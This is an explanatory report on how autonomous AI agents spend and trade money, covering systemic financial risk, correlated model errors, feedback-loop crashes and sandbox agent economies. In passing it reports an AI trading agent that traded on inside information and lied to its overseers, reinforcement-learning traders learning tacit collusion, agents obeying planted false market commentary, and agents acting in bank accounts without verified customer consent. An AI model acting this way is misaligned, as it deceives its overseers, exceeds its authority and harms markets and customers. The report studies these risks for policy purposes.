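# Containing the economic activity of autonomous AI agents to limit systemic financial risk

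## What are AI agents doing with money, and when does a loss become systemic?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement. Since 2025, people and firms have begun to give agents money to spend. Agents buy data and computing time from other software, help fill shopping baskets and, in a few settings, make payments without asking anyone first. Central banks worry about customers whose agents pay the wrong party. They also worry about the financial system as a whole if a great many agents move money in the same direction within minutes. Containment means any restriction, enforced from outside the agent, on what it can pay, hold or trade, or on how far its losses can spread.

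### From the standing order to the agent

With a standing order, the account holder fixes the amount, recipient and date of each payment in advance. An agent receives a goal instead, which is the difference identified in *Agentic Payments* (2026), an article in the September monthly report of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Rule-based software always returns the same output for the same input. An agent, which usually runs on a large language model, selects its actions by probability and context, so nobody can fully predict its next payment or be sure of reproducing the last one. A mandate, which is a recorded authorisation, limits what the agent may buy or pay, for whom, up to what amount and until when. The Bundesbank compares this to a direct debit, where a customer lets a company collect its bills without approving each one.

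Shopping agents vary in how much they decide for the user. In the simplest case, the user picks the shoes, the price and the card, and the agent only starts the payment. *Agents of change*, a speech by Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026), describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to refill the fridge. The agent would then choose the groceries and the shop, and perhaps also how and when to pay. A faulty shopping agent can therefore make payments that its user never had in mind, whereas a faulty standing order repeats one wrong payment.

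A company's treasury department has to keep enough cash in the right accounts to pay wages, suppliers and lenders. Ordinary software already helps, for example by moving everything above €1 million into a savings account each evening. An agent with the goal of keeping the company liquid at the lowest cost could also plan, bundle and time outgoing payments, and shift cash between banks when interest rates change or there is bad news about one of the banks. The Bundesbank lists planning and bundling payments and managing liquidity among the main institutional uses of agents. The sums are far larger than in shopping, and a company's balance often exceeds what deposit insurance covers, so its treasurer has a reason to leave a troubled bank early.

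The contrast between agents and conventional software needs most care in trading, where conventional algorithms are already fast, automatic and capable of losing a lot of money. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) distinguishes the two by how they connect to other systems. A conventional algorithm usually sits inside one institution and follows one strategy on one venue, under the firm's own risk controls. An agent might buy market data from a second agent, ask a third for analysis and pay another service to execute the order, and each of these may depend on somebody else's model or cloud. The paper also defines the field by authority over money, so a simple script that controls a wallet may fall within it, while a sophisticated customer-service bot that cannot create an obligation does not. That seems the right test for containment, but it makes agents harder to count, because a ledger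 doesn't show whether a transaction came from a sophisticated program or a simple one.

### How a payment goes through

A payment rail is a system that moves money between parties, such as a card network, a bank transfer system or a stablecoin ledger. On most rails, a payment passes through three stages. In authorisation, the payer consents, and the payer's bank checks who is asking and whether the money or credit is available. In clearing, the banks exchange the payment details and work out what each owes the other. In settlement, the money moves between the banks, often across accounts they hold at the central bank.

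A card customer can leave the shop once the payment is authorized, but settlement typically follows a day or more later, and card rules let the customer dispute the charge for some time after that. The delay is inconvenient for shops, but it leaves time to catch mistakes. A share trade also goes through stages, from order to trade to clearing to settlement. Systems for large payments remove the delay. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for transfers between banks, settles each transfer individually and immediately.

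Stablecoins shorten the path in another way. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value against a currency, usually backed by reserves. A shared ledger (a blockchain) records which address holds which tokens, and a stablecoin wallet holds the secret key that signs transfers from an address. Anyone who has the key can spend the balance, so an agent given the key can spend all of it unless the wallet's software or provider adds a limit.

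The most widely deployed protocol for agents' stablecoin payments is x402. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a purchase works. The agent asks a server for something that costs money, such as the answer to a data query. The server replies with a "payment required" message and its terms. The agent signs an authorisation for that sum, an intermediary called a facilitator submits it to the ledger and pays the ledger's fee, and the tokens move. No bank reviews the payment, and there is no separate clearing stage. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the result is indistinguishable on the ledger from any other authorised transfer of the same type. Enforcing a rule that applied only to agents would therefore require some other way to identify them.

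### Private losses and systemic ones

If a faulty agent sends one user's life savings to a fraudster, it is a disaster for the user, but the bank opens the next morning and everybody else's payments go through. A large loss is not necessarily systemic either. An investment fund can lose a billion dollars without the loss spreading further if its investors can bear it and nobody had lent the fund money.

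Systemic risk is the risk that losses or failures spread until the financial system can no longer provide services the economy needs, such as payments, credit and the safekeeping of savings. Whether a loss becomes systemic therefore depends on what follows it. When many firms hold the same asset or rely on the same model, one error hurts them all at once and leaves few healthy firms to take over the business of those that fail. Forced sales spread losses by lowering prices. A borrower whose collateral has fallen in value has to sell, which pushes the price down further and forces other borrowers to sell too. In a run, depositors who expect others to withdraw have good reason to go first, because a bank that has lent their money out cannot pay everyone at once.

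Payment infrastructure can also fail, leaving even sound firms unable to pay. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that Fedwire carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and that the private alternatives lack the capacity to take on all of that traffic.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, connected agents to two of these routes in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports his warning that trading models could produce herd-like behaviour and that even legitimate agents, acting for ordinary bank customers, could accelerate runs. A systemic loss does not require a malfunction. If a million treasury agents moved deposits out of one bank on the same afternoon, the bank could fail even if every transfer were correct,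 authorised and in the interest of the company that made it.

This is also why private firms alone cannot be expected to prevent enough of the harm. Suppose a company could put a tighter limit on its treasury agent for $1 million a year, and the limit would reduce expected annual losses by $600,000 for the company and $2 million for other firms and depositors. The total benefit would exceed the cost by $1.6 million, but the company would be $400,000 worse off, so it declines. Economists call the $2 million an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Competition makes the problem worse, because a treasurer whose agent is slow to leave a failing bank will be among the last to withdraw.

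Lawsuits could in principle make whoever caused the harm pay for it, but in a market crash it is very hard to show whose sale did the damage, and limited liability caps what a company's owners can lose. Responsibility is unsettled even for an ordinary mistaken purchase. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* lists the user, the platform that ran the agent, the developer of the model and the merchant as candidates.

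Banks and card networks spend heavily against fraud, in large part because they often have to reimburse the victims. Their controls on agents are therefore probably fairly good at stopping stolen or mistaken payments, but much weaker at stopping a million correct payments that together cause harm. Breeden makes a related point about trading. She thinks the question for financial stability now includes whether the system can observe and contain the behaviour that results from firms' models, as well as how each firm uses them.

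### How far adoption has gone

The Bundesbank judged in September 2026 that agent payments had only a small market share and were mostly at an early stage of development, but it did not give a percentage. Some retail applications are live, but often as tests or pilots. Breeden gave a similar account on 30 June 2026. She said that shoppers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, with humans still making the payment, and that trading firms were using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. Her account of trading firms relied on a practitioners' review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, and she warned that the position could change quickly.

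A much larger figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which found that 52% of financial firms surveyed had adopted agentic AI. That total includes 23% at the two most advanced stages, "scaling" or "transforming", and 29% running pilots. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed controls on agents in June, and Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) cited the same 52% alongside its account of the proposals.

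The 52% figure is the share of surveyed firms reporting agentic AI for any purpose, not a measure of payments or trades. A bank whose agent sorts customer complaints counts the same as one whose agent moves deposits, and four of the five most common uses of AI in the survey were back-office work. The sample was 352 firms, 203 of them fintechs, which volunteered their answers between October 2025 and January 2026. The Cambridge researchers caution that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to respond. Fintechs also reported more agentic AI than traditional institutions did, 57% against 45%, so the mix of firms probably raises the total too.

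Stablecoin payments are easier to count because the ledger is public, but they are harder to interpret. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on the Base blockchain between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. In 21% of the payments, the payer and the recipient were the same wallet or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, which might be an attempt to inflate activity or a platform's internal bookkeeping. The remaining 15% went to recipients that the researchers could not link to the payer.

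The uncertainty is even wider by value. At most $20.3 million was not provably artificial, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached an identified service. The genuine total presumably lies between those figures. Producing all 136.7 million payments artificially would have required about $356,000 in ledger fees, which the facilitators would have paid. Nothing on the ledger proves that an AI agent, rather than an ordinary script, signed a given payment.

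Other counts do not settle the matter. Visa and the data firm Artemis counted 109.6 million x402 payments, worth $15.0 million, across several blockchains from its launch in May 2025 to 21 April 2026, after removing the artificial trading and testing they had identified. The average is about 14 cents a payment, although Visa describes it as a fraction of a cent. Their filter evidently left in much that Ling and colleagues would class as internal. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported the latest total on 14 October, a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million payments on Base. Over 87% of the payments that Chainalysis examined were for ten cents or less, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. The small difference between this total and June's 136.7 million is not evidence of growth, because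 the two counts may follow different rules.

The amounts are tiny whichever count is used. Cards from German providers were used for about 14.5 billion payments in 2025, based on figures in the Bundesbank's *Card payments remain on an upward trend*. At that rate, they match the nine-month x402 count in three and a half days. The $44.1 million, including the fictitious part, is less than Fedwire moves in an average second of a working day.

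Public ledgers do not capture everything, however. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reported that large banks told Barr about agents trying to act in customers' accounts when the bank could not verify that the customer had agreed. Barr did not say how many incidents there were. Because agents still handle so little money, there is hardly any record of how they behave in a financial crisis. The direct evidence is limited to simulations and small incidents. The rest comes from bank runs, crypto markets and older trading algorithms, which may or may not be a good guide to how agents behave.

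### Where containment can act

Someone other than the agent can impose a limit in four places. The first is the market's boundary. Agents could deal mainly with one another in a sandbox economy, a set of linked digital markets more or less separated from the human economy, with controls on whatever crosses between the two. The second is the payment itself. The payment rail compares each transfer with the agent's mandate, or with a spending limit, and refuses anything beyond it. That would help the user with the faulty agent, but it would not stop a million treasury transfers that were each within their own limit. The third is access to the financial system. A bank, card network or stablecoin issuer can close or freeze the agent's account, card or wallet, which is less selective because it blocks every payment the agent would make through it. The fourth is the trading venue, where the operator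 can use a circuit breaker to pause or slow a whole market when prices move too far, or a kill switch to stop a single firm's system and cancel its open orders.

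## How could many agents acting together start a financial crisis?

The million treasury agents could empty one bank without communicating if they all received the same news and processed it in the same way. This would be a common response. It differs from herding, in which many traders or depositors act the same way at once because they follow one another, as when a saver joins a queue outside a bank because others are queuing. Evidence that AI agents rarely herd is therefore little help in predicting whether they would all react alike to the same headline.

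### Similar models, similar trades

If a thousand traders make unrelated mistakes, most of the mistakes cancel out, because some traders buy too much while others sell too much. Shared mistakes do not cancel. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put this into a formula. They take each trade and remove the part that reflects the gap between the market price and the asset's true value. What remains, the residual, might be an error or a reasonable reaction to something else, such as a recent trend. The variance of the average residual, which measures how far the whole group strays, is

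(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of one trader's residual, and ρ is the average correlation between the residuals of two traders. The first term shrinks towards zero as more traders join. The second does not depend on N at all.

To estimate how well language models' errors cancel out, researchers gave seven models 64 invented market scenarios and averaged five answers from each model to each scenario. The residual error of a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging across more models could not reduce the variance below about 0.010. By that measure, averaging any number of these models cancels errors about as well as averaging two independent traders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a lower estimate from a prediction market, where ten forecasters tuned to human preferences were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

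The correlation between two models rose with their general capability, and whether the same company had built both made no significant difference. If that holds up, a firm that uses a different vendor from its competitors gets less diversification than it would expect, and even less as models improve. The finding is tentative because seven models make only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could affect much of the result.

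*Machine Spirits* (2026) found a wide range of behaviour among different models in asset markets, which seems to contradict the result from Ross and colleagues. Both results could be right, because Ross and colleagues subtract each model's typical response before comparing the residuals. A model that usually takes more risk and one that usually takes less can still shift from their usual behaviour in the same direction on the same day.

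Agents can also act alike for reasons unrelated to the model. When Ross and colleagues put agents into a simulated market, the largest source of shared behaviour was that the agents all started with the same cash and shares, so they hit their limits at about the same time. Investors who have crowded into one position have the same problem, with or without AI.

### When falling prices cause more selling

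A crash usually needs a feedback loop, in which sales lower the price and the lower price triggers more sales. Without one, many agents responding in the same way might move the price only once.

Suppose a share trades at $100 and the market consists of 1,000 agents who each own 100 shares. As in Ross and colleagues' simulation, the price falls by δ dollars for every share that the average agent sells. δ is $0.25 in a deep market, which has many willing buyers, and $0.75 in a thin one. All agents follow the same risk rule, under which each sells two shares for every dollar the price fell in the previous round. Then bad news lowers the price by $2.

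In the deep market, each agent sells four shares and the price falls by another $1. Each then sells two shares, which lowers the price by another 50 cents, and so on. In the thin market, selling four shares each lowers the price by $3, so each agent sells six in the next round.

| Round | Price in the deep market | Price in the thin market |
|---|---|---|
| After the news | $98.00 | $98.00 |
| 1 | $97.00 | $95.00 |
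| 2 | $96.50 | $90.50 |
| 3 | $96.25 | $83.75 |
| 4 | $96.13 | $73.63 |
| 5 | $96.06 | $58.44 |

Each fall equals the previous fall times a multiplier, m = δ × k, where k is the number of shares an agent sells per dollar of decline. In the deep market, m is 0.5, so the falls shrink toward zero. The total fall is the first fall divided by (1 − m), or $4, and the price settles at $96. In the thin market, m is 1.5, so each fall is larger than the last. If no buyers arrive, the selling ends only when the agents have no shares left, at a price of $23.

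The multiplier also depends on how many traders follow the rule. If only a fraction s of them do and the rest stay out, m becomes δ × k × s, and in the thin market the loop dies out once s is below two-thirds. The feedback weakens further if the others buy. With two-thirds selling under the rule and the remaining third buying half a share for each dollar of decline, m would be 0.875 and the price would settle at $84. A common response is therefore dangerous in combination with feedback because it raises s and removes the buyers.

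In the formula, the price follows the same path whether a round lasts a day or a second. But outside investors need time to notice that a share has become cheap and to find the money to buy it, so a loop that runs in seconds may finish before they can buy.

The example keeps δ fixed, which is probably too optimistic because buyers tend to withdraw when prices fall fast. Danielsson (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, that the state of the system matters more than the size of the shock. In the table, the same $2 of bad news has little effect in one market but causes a collapse in the other.

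A rule for agents to sell into a falling market can be sensible for each seller. Danielsson gives the example of the investment firm Archegos, which failed in 2021. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while the slowest banks, Credit Suisse and Nomura, lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion.

Economists have mostly studied feedback loops between trading and prices among institutions that borrow heavily. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models such a loop among ordinary savers advised by agents built on a few language models. Each agent runs a risk check on shared market data, the clients' combined orders move prices, and the new prices go into the next risk check. Agents recommending selling at the same time is enough to cause this, even if no client is in debt.

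### Learning to collude

If traders who know something about an asset all trade aggressively on it, their orders push the price to the right level and the profit disappears. If they all hold back, the price stays wrong for longer and each of them earns more. Human traders would normally need an agreement to hold back, and such agreements are illegal in most markets.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether programs could get there without an agreement. Their simulated market has at least two informed traders who know the asset's value, some noise traders who buy and sell at random, a group of investors who ignore news about the value, and a market maker who sets the price. The informed traders are reinforcement-learning programs, which try out actions and repeat those that have paid well. They use a simple method called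 Q-learning, which keeps a score for every action in every situation and updates it after each trade:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + discounted value of the best next action)

The forgetting rate, α, sets how much weight the programs give the latest trade relative to past experience. The programs could not send messages and had no instruction to cooperate, but they ended up with profits above the competitive level.

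The trading programs learned to hold back from aggressive trading in two ways. Where there was little random trading and prices tracked the asset's value only loosely, they learned to punish each other for trading aggressively. They held back as long as the price stayed near its expected level and traded aggressively once it moved far away, which made it unprofitable for any one program to trade aggressively on its own. In markets with more random trading, or where prices track value more closely, this punishment does not work, but the programs still held back because of a bias in how they learned.

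An example with invented numbers shows how the bias arises. Suppose an aggressive strategy earns 10 on average but with large swings, and a cautious one earns a steady 7. If α is 0.5 and we ignore the value of future actions, one unlucky loss of 10 cuts the aggressive strategy's score from 10 to 0, so the program switches to the cautious one. Programs of this kind experiment less over time, so it may never retry the aggressive strategy often enough to correct the score. With α at 0.05, the same loss would only reduce the score to 9, and the program would keep using the aggressive strategy. Dou and colleagues call the first route to collusion "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

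Neither kind of collusion is itself a crisis, but the simulations also produced more mispricing and lower liquidity, which corresponds to a higher δ in the example above. A market with colluding agents might therefore look calm and still be more likely to collapse after bad news. That link is an inference, since the paper studies competition and the quality of prices, and presents its work as a proof of concept.

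Another reason for caution is that all the programs in the main simulations ran the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues reply that this might happen in practice, because firms often build on similar models. They also ran a version in which the programs could choose how advanced an algorithm to use, and they often settled together on less advanced ones.

The wider literature has the same weakness. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that it deals almost entirely with markets where every firm uses the same algorithm, and mostly with only two firms, although laboratory experiments with people show that collusion gets harder as the number of participants grows. The results are therefore more relevant to a market with a few large trading firms than to one with a million household agents. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou,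 2026) found signs of collusion in some simulations of electricity markets, which typically have few participants.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. This is a fair legal point, because antitrust rules generally require an agreement. It matters less for financial stability, because a thin market is a problem whatever its cause. If anything, the objection implies that prosecutors could do little about the behaviour and that any remedy would have to come from market design.

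Language-model agents may collude too, though perhaps less predictably. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes simulated auctions in which sellers colluded more when they could communicate. How much they tended to collude varied between models and with instructions about oversight and urgency.

There is less evidence on manipulation. CNA reported Barr's warning that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets. Danielsson cites a 2024 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which an AI system, told to obey securities law and maximise profits, traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. The experiment shows that one agent can break the rules without being told to, but not that many agents would do so together.

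### One bad input, many bad trades

In February 1814, a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover and falsely reported that Napoleon was dead. London share prices rose until the hoax was exposed. Danielsson suggests that a convincing fake video about a failing bank could now move prices worldwide within seconds, before anyone could check it.

Ross and colleagues tested something similar in their simulated market, which has one asset. Over 100 rounds, the asset's true value jumps from $100 to $120 and later drops to $90. In each run, agents based on a single language model trade alongside noise traders. When the agents received a reasonably accurate signal of the asset's value, they narrowed the gap between price and value as their share of the market grew. With no noise traders left, the gap averaged between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model.

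The researchers then added eight pieces of market commentary to what every agent read in every round, each claiming that the signal overstated the true value by 25–30%. When agents made up the whole market, the gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times that in a market of only noise traders. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value under neutral commentary, but under the false commentary only 68% did for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. Traders acting at random would have done less damage, because their errors would have cancelled out.

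This test is close to a worst case, because real agents would read sources that disagree. The commentary also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test measures whether they follow a planted instruction as well as whether they believe a false claim. Each condition had only three runs. Even with neutral commentary, prices became more volatile as the agents' share of the market rose.

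A shared fault could have the same effect without any deception. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted firms in many industries at once, and Breeden wants authorities to assume that simultaneous failures at several firms are more likely than they previously thought. An update to a widely used language model could change how thousands of agents react to bad news. The agents would keep trading, unlike a crashed computer, and their owners might not notice the change until the next shock.

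### Do language models follow the crowd?

The most reassuring evidence comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Hansen and Lee (2025). They gave four language models a trading experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Participants trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each gets a private signal about its value that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing.

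In one version of the game, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so following one's own signal is always best. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the price adjusts slowly, so following the crowd is sometimes profitable. The models followed their own signal in 97% of these decisions and the professionals in 51%. Herding would have been profitable in a little over a third of the models' decisions, but they never herded.

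The models avoided herding largely because they failed to learn from other traders. When asked to explain their decisions, they worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone in nearly two-thirds of the explanations, ignoring the information in earlier trades. In one session, after four sales in a row, two agents bought at 15.52 despite a bad signal, and one of them explained that the signal by itself implied a value of 30. Such explanations are not always a reliable guide to how a model reached its decision.

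A trading firm would try to correct that failure. After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Firms that deploy agents therefore have a financial reason to remove the trait that made the agents look safe.

Even if agents imitated each other less, they could still all make the same trade because they relied on the same signal. Suppose an asset is worthless and a thousand agents each receive a separate signal that is right 70% of the time. About 700 sell and 300 buy, so the market as a whole gets the direction right. If all thousand instead receive the same signal, there is a 30% chance that they all buy the worthless asset. Both groups would get a perfect score on Hansen and Lee's measure, because every agent followed its own signal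 and ignored the crowd. Hansen and Lee state that their study does not cover the risks from shared models.

One variation of the experiment changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. All the agents running the older model made the same mistake without copying it from one another.

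Other experiments have had mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) compares markets made up of one model with markets where several models compete. According to Hansen and Lee's summary, prices were close to the asset's true value, which would make bubbles less likely. But the agents had all the information they needed to calculate that value, so they had little reason to follow other traders.

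In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira simulates a stock market in which language-model traders face value investors, contrarians and trend followers. He stresses that, unlike conventional algorithms, language models have no clear trading rule or objective that an observer could inspect. The simulation is useful for studying how different strategies interact, but it can't be used to determine how much they would differ in practice, because the designer chooses which ones to include.

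The strongest evidence against a uniform response comes from *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues. Its agents own shares in an investment fund and decide whether to withdraw their money early. The more agents withdraw, the worse it is to stay. When the fund's investments were clearly good or clearly bad, language-model agents all made the same choice. In the middle range, where the best choice depends on what everyone else does, agents running the same model with identical prompts formed different expectations, and only some of them withdrew.

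The disagreement mostly disappeared when each agent received its own slightly inaccurate signal about the investments. The agents then formed similar expectations about one another and left at around the same threshold, as economic theory predicts. If the fund occasionally defaulted, Q-learning agents left too often even when it was in good shape, because a few bad experiences put them off staying. A co-author told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that the two kinds of agent would probably also react differently to swing pricing, a rule that makes departing investors bear the cost of leaving. A containment measure that discourages one kind of agent from leaving might therefore have little effect on another.

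### How likely is a crash caused by agents?

Danielsson, who is among the most worried, expects most financial institutions to end up using the same few models and the same data vendors. He argues that a bank tries to maximise profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day it tries only to survive. It can then either run, by selling assets and withdrawing funding, or stay. Bank treasuries, which make this decision, are already among the largest users of AI in banking.

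If one AI system pulls its money out, prices move, and others may treat the movement as information and follow. Central banks respond at human speed, so a system that predicts help will come too late has even more reason to pull out. Danielsson thinks this could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. He adds that AI systems would be a stabilising force if they stayed in the market, and that together they could absorb a shock instead of amplifying it.

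The experiments support only parts of this argument. Ross and colleagues confirm that models can make correlated errors, although in their data the errors have more to do with capability than with the choice of vendor. Hansen and Lee's results are evidence against the idea that agents will treat each other's trades as information, at least until firms train them to. Anand and colleagues found that language models made different choices in the situation where Danielsson expects them to act alike, but their Q-learning agents ran even when they shouldn't have. None of these experiments shows what an agent would do in a rare crisis. Danielsson argues that AI has learned least about such events, which come after years of good performance have led people to trust it.

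In *Financial Stability Challenges in the Age of AI*, a presentation to a workshop of European financial authorities, Korinek (2025) predicted a risk that the next crash would come from the economy of AI agents. He argued briefly that automated selling has caused trouble before, in the 1987 stock market crash and in more recent flash crashes, and that agents are faster and harder to understand than earlier programs. The cause in 1987 was "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling as prices fell, which is essentially the rule in the example above. The 1987 crash shows that such a rule can be disastrous when enough investors follow it. Whether agents will adopt one depends on their owners' instructions and on how the models behave under stress, and Korinek gave no probability or date for his prediction.

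Agents probably control too little money today to start a crash by themselves. In the thin market above, two-thirds of traders had to follow the same rule. But agents can contribute to a common response without placing orders. If enough portfolio managers act on similar research from agents, the market will move much as it would if the agents had traded.

In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements put language-model agents in charge of simulated investment portfolios and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, to see what makes their decisions more or less alike. Breeden says the aim is to learn which aspects of an agent's design could drive herding, and that the work could also explore whether building public policy goals into agents' objectives would help. As of its last update in June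 2026, the project was still under way and had published no results.

Independent research has not supplied the missing evidence. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey published in May, considers it plausible that similar agents could exit a market at the same time, but found no studies of the combined effect on a market of agents deployed at scale. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) says that no experiment has tested whether agents follow the crowd more in stressed markets, although its own model of the risk assumes that they do.

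## How would a separate economy for AI agents work?

Nobody knows how large numbers of AI agents would behave in a crisis, so one option is to limit in advance how far a crisis could spread. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes doing this with a sandbox economy, where agents trade in separate markets. If prices in those markets collapsed, ideally people's wages, deposits and mortgages outside the sandbox would be unaffected.

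### Origin and permeability

Tomašev and colleagues describe a sandbox economy by its origin and its permeability. The origin is intentional if somebody builds the economy for a purpose, such as safe experiments, and spontaneous if it simply grows as people adopt agents. Permeability is how far events inside can affect the outside, and the reverse.

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulated economy that was deliberately built for AI agents and completely sealed off, so no one outside could lose money through it. It was set in the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, and run by 100 language-model agents. The agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices for up to 26 simulated weeks.

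In a spontaneous and fully permeable sandbox, by contrast, agents are in practice taking part in the ordinary economy. Agents that pay through the x402 protocol are already close to this. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the protocol's default currency is USDC, a dollar stablecoin. An agent that earns USDC already holds money that is used outside the sandbox, so little separates it from the ordinary economy.

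Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast and permeable agent economy to arise by accident unless something changes. Their main reason is that permeability depends on the separate decisions of many companies and customers, so no single actor controls it. Suppose ten payment companies could connect agent markets to ordinary bank accounts. If nine refuse, the tenth takes all the business and connects the markets anyway, so each company has little reason to refuse. The paper also calls permeability a "controllable design variable", which is true only if the companies can agree on a limit or somebody has the power to impose one on all of them.

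Even among blockchains, there is no single boundary at which to contain agents. Jin and colleagues found 386,665 registered agent identities on 26 networks, though some may not belong to active agents. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities, while Base had 79% of the feedback records about agents. An operator who disliked the rules on one network could probably move to another.

### A currency only for agents

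In one of Tomašev and colleagues' examples, two people's personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One user cares most about being near the beach and the other about public transport. One assistant could give up some of what its user wants in return for payment in a currency that only agents use, instead of dollars, and later spend that currency on a request that matters more to its user.

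An agent-only currency would partly insulate everyone else, because a loss of confidence in it would not directly reduce the value of a bank deposit. It would also make it harder to take money out of agent markets quickly. If a million agents sold their assets for USDC, they could send it anywhere within seconds, and if their owners then exchanged it for dollars, the issuer might have to sell reserves in a hurry. An agent-only currency would have to pass through a boundary gate, a regulated point where money, data or another resource crosses between agent markets and the human economy. The gate's operator could slow conversions, and people could check the large ones.

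Several specialised currencies might isolate risks further, so that a collapse in the one used to buy computing time would not directly affect the one used for travel. Tomašev and colleagues draw on community currencies, which are alternative money issued by some citizens' groups, companies and local authorities. Some proposals for community currencies rule out any exchange into ordinary money, and a looser version would allow it up to a low limit.

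But complete separation would defeat the purpose. Tomašev and colleagues concede that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", because agents also have to deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money. The holidaymaker wants a real room, and the hotel has to pay its cleaners in a currency that their landlords accept. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this the "leakage problem" in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a follow-up published in December. An agent market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every channel that lets it do so can also let harm out.

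The same value gives people a reason to bypass the gate. Suppose two companies each have an account inside the sandbox and a bank account outside it. One company can transfer agent currency to the other inside and receive dollars for it outside, without anything passing through the gate. Tomašev and colleagues want the operator to tie every agent to a verified legal owner before it may trade. That would help investigators find such deals afterwards, but the transfer would look like any other payment when it happened.

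The currency would also have to circulate, and in the Pokhara simulation money largely stopped moving. After Regmi and colleagues gave 20 of the agents a cash transfer of 5,000 rupees, 96.7% of it was still unspent 311 time steps later, and businesses changed the prices of only 0.3% of the items on their menus. Switching to a different language model affected every outcome the researchers measured, so other agents might spend more freely. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised pilots on specific tasks, such as managing a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. The simulation mainly suggests that such a pilot could look stable just because the agents hardly traded.

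### What happens if conversion is capped?

Suppose the agent markets inside a sandbox are worth $10 billion. Outside people and firms own $2 billion of that as an investment. The other $8 billion is credits that agents use among themselves and that nobody outside has paid for. The operator of the gate between the sandbox and the outside economy lets at most $200 million leave each day. Now suppose everything in the sandbox loses 60% of its value.

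The outsiders lose $1.2 billion at once, regardless of the cap, because they already owned the assets when the price fell and no money had to cross the boundary. If outsiders ultimately owned the remaining $8 billion too, their loss would be $6 billion.

The cap does limit how fast investors and agents can convert what is left into ordinary money. The market is now worth $4 billion, which would take at least 20 days to convert. Without a cap, holders could try to convert all of it on the first day, and whoever backs the currency might have to sell reserves to pay them, lowering the price of assets that banks and funds also hold. The cap protects outside markets from this sudden selling, but investors who see the crash coming lose more because of it. With one day's warning, they could take out at most $200 million and avoid $120 million of the loss. The cap also gives them a reason to join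 the queue at the first sign of trouble.

The crash could also make a lender insolvent even if it had never bought or sold anything in an agent market. For example, one of the outside investors might have borrowed $700 million and pledged agent assets worth $1 billion as collateral. After the crash, the collateral is worth $400 million. If the borrower has nothing else to repay with, the lender loses $300 million. A lender with only $250 million of capital, its own money for absorbing losses, would then be insolvent.

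The cap makes the lender's position worse. Even if it could use the whole daily allowance, it would need two days to turn the collateral into cash, and its own creditors may not wait. It might have to sell government bonds or other loans instead, which would spread the losses to firms that have nothing to do with agents.

| | No cap | Cap of $200 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' loss | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
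| Lender's share of that loss | $300 million | $300 million |
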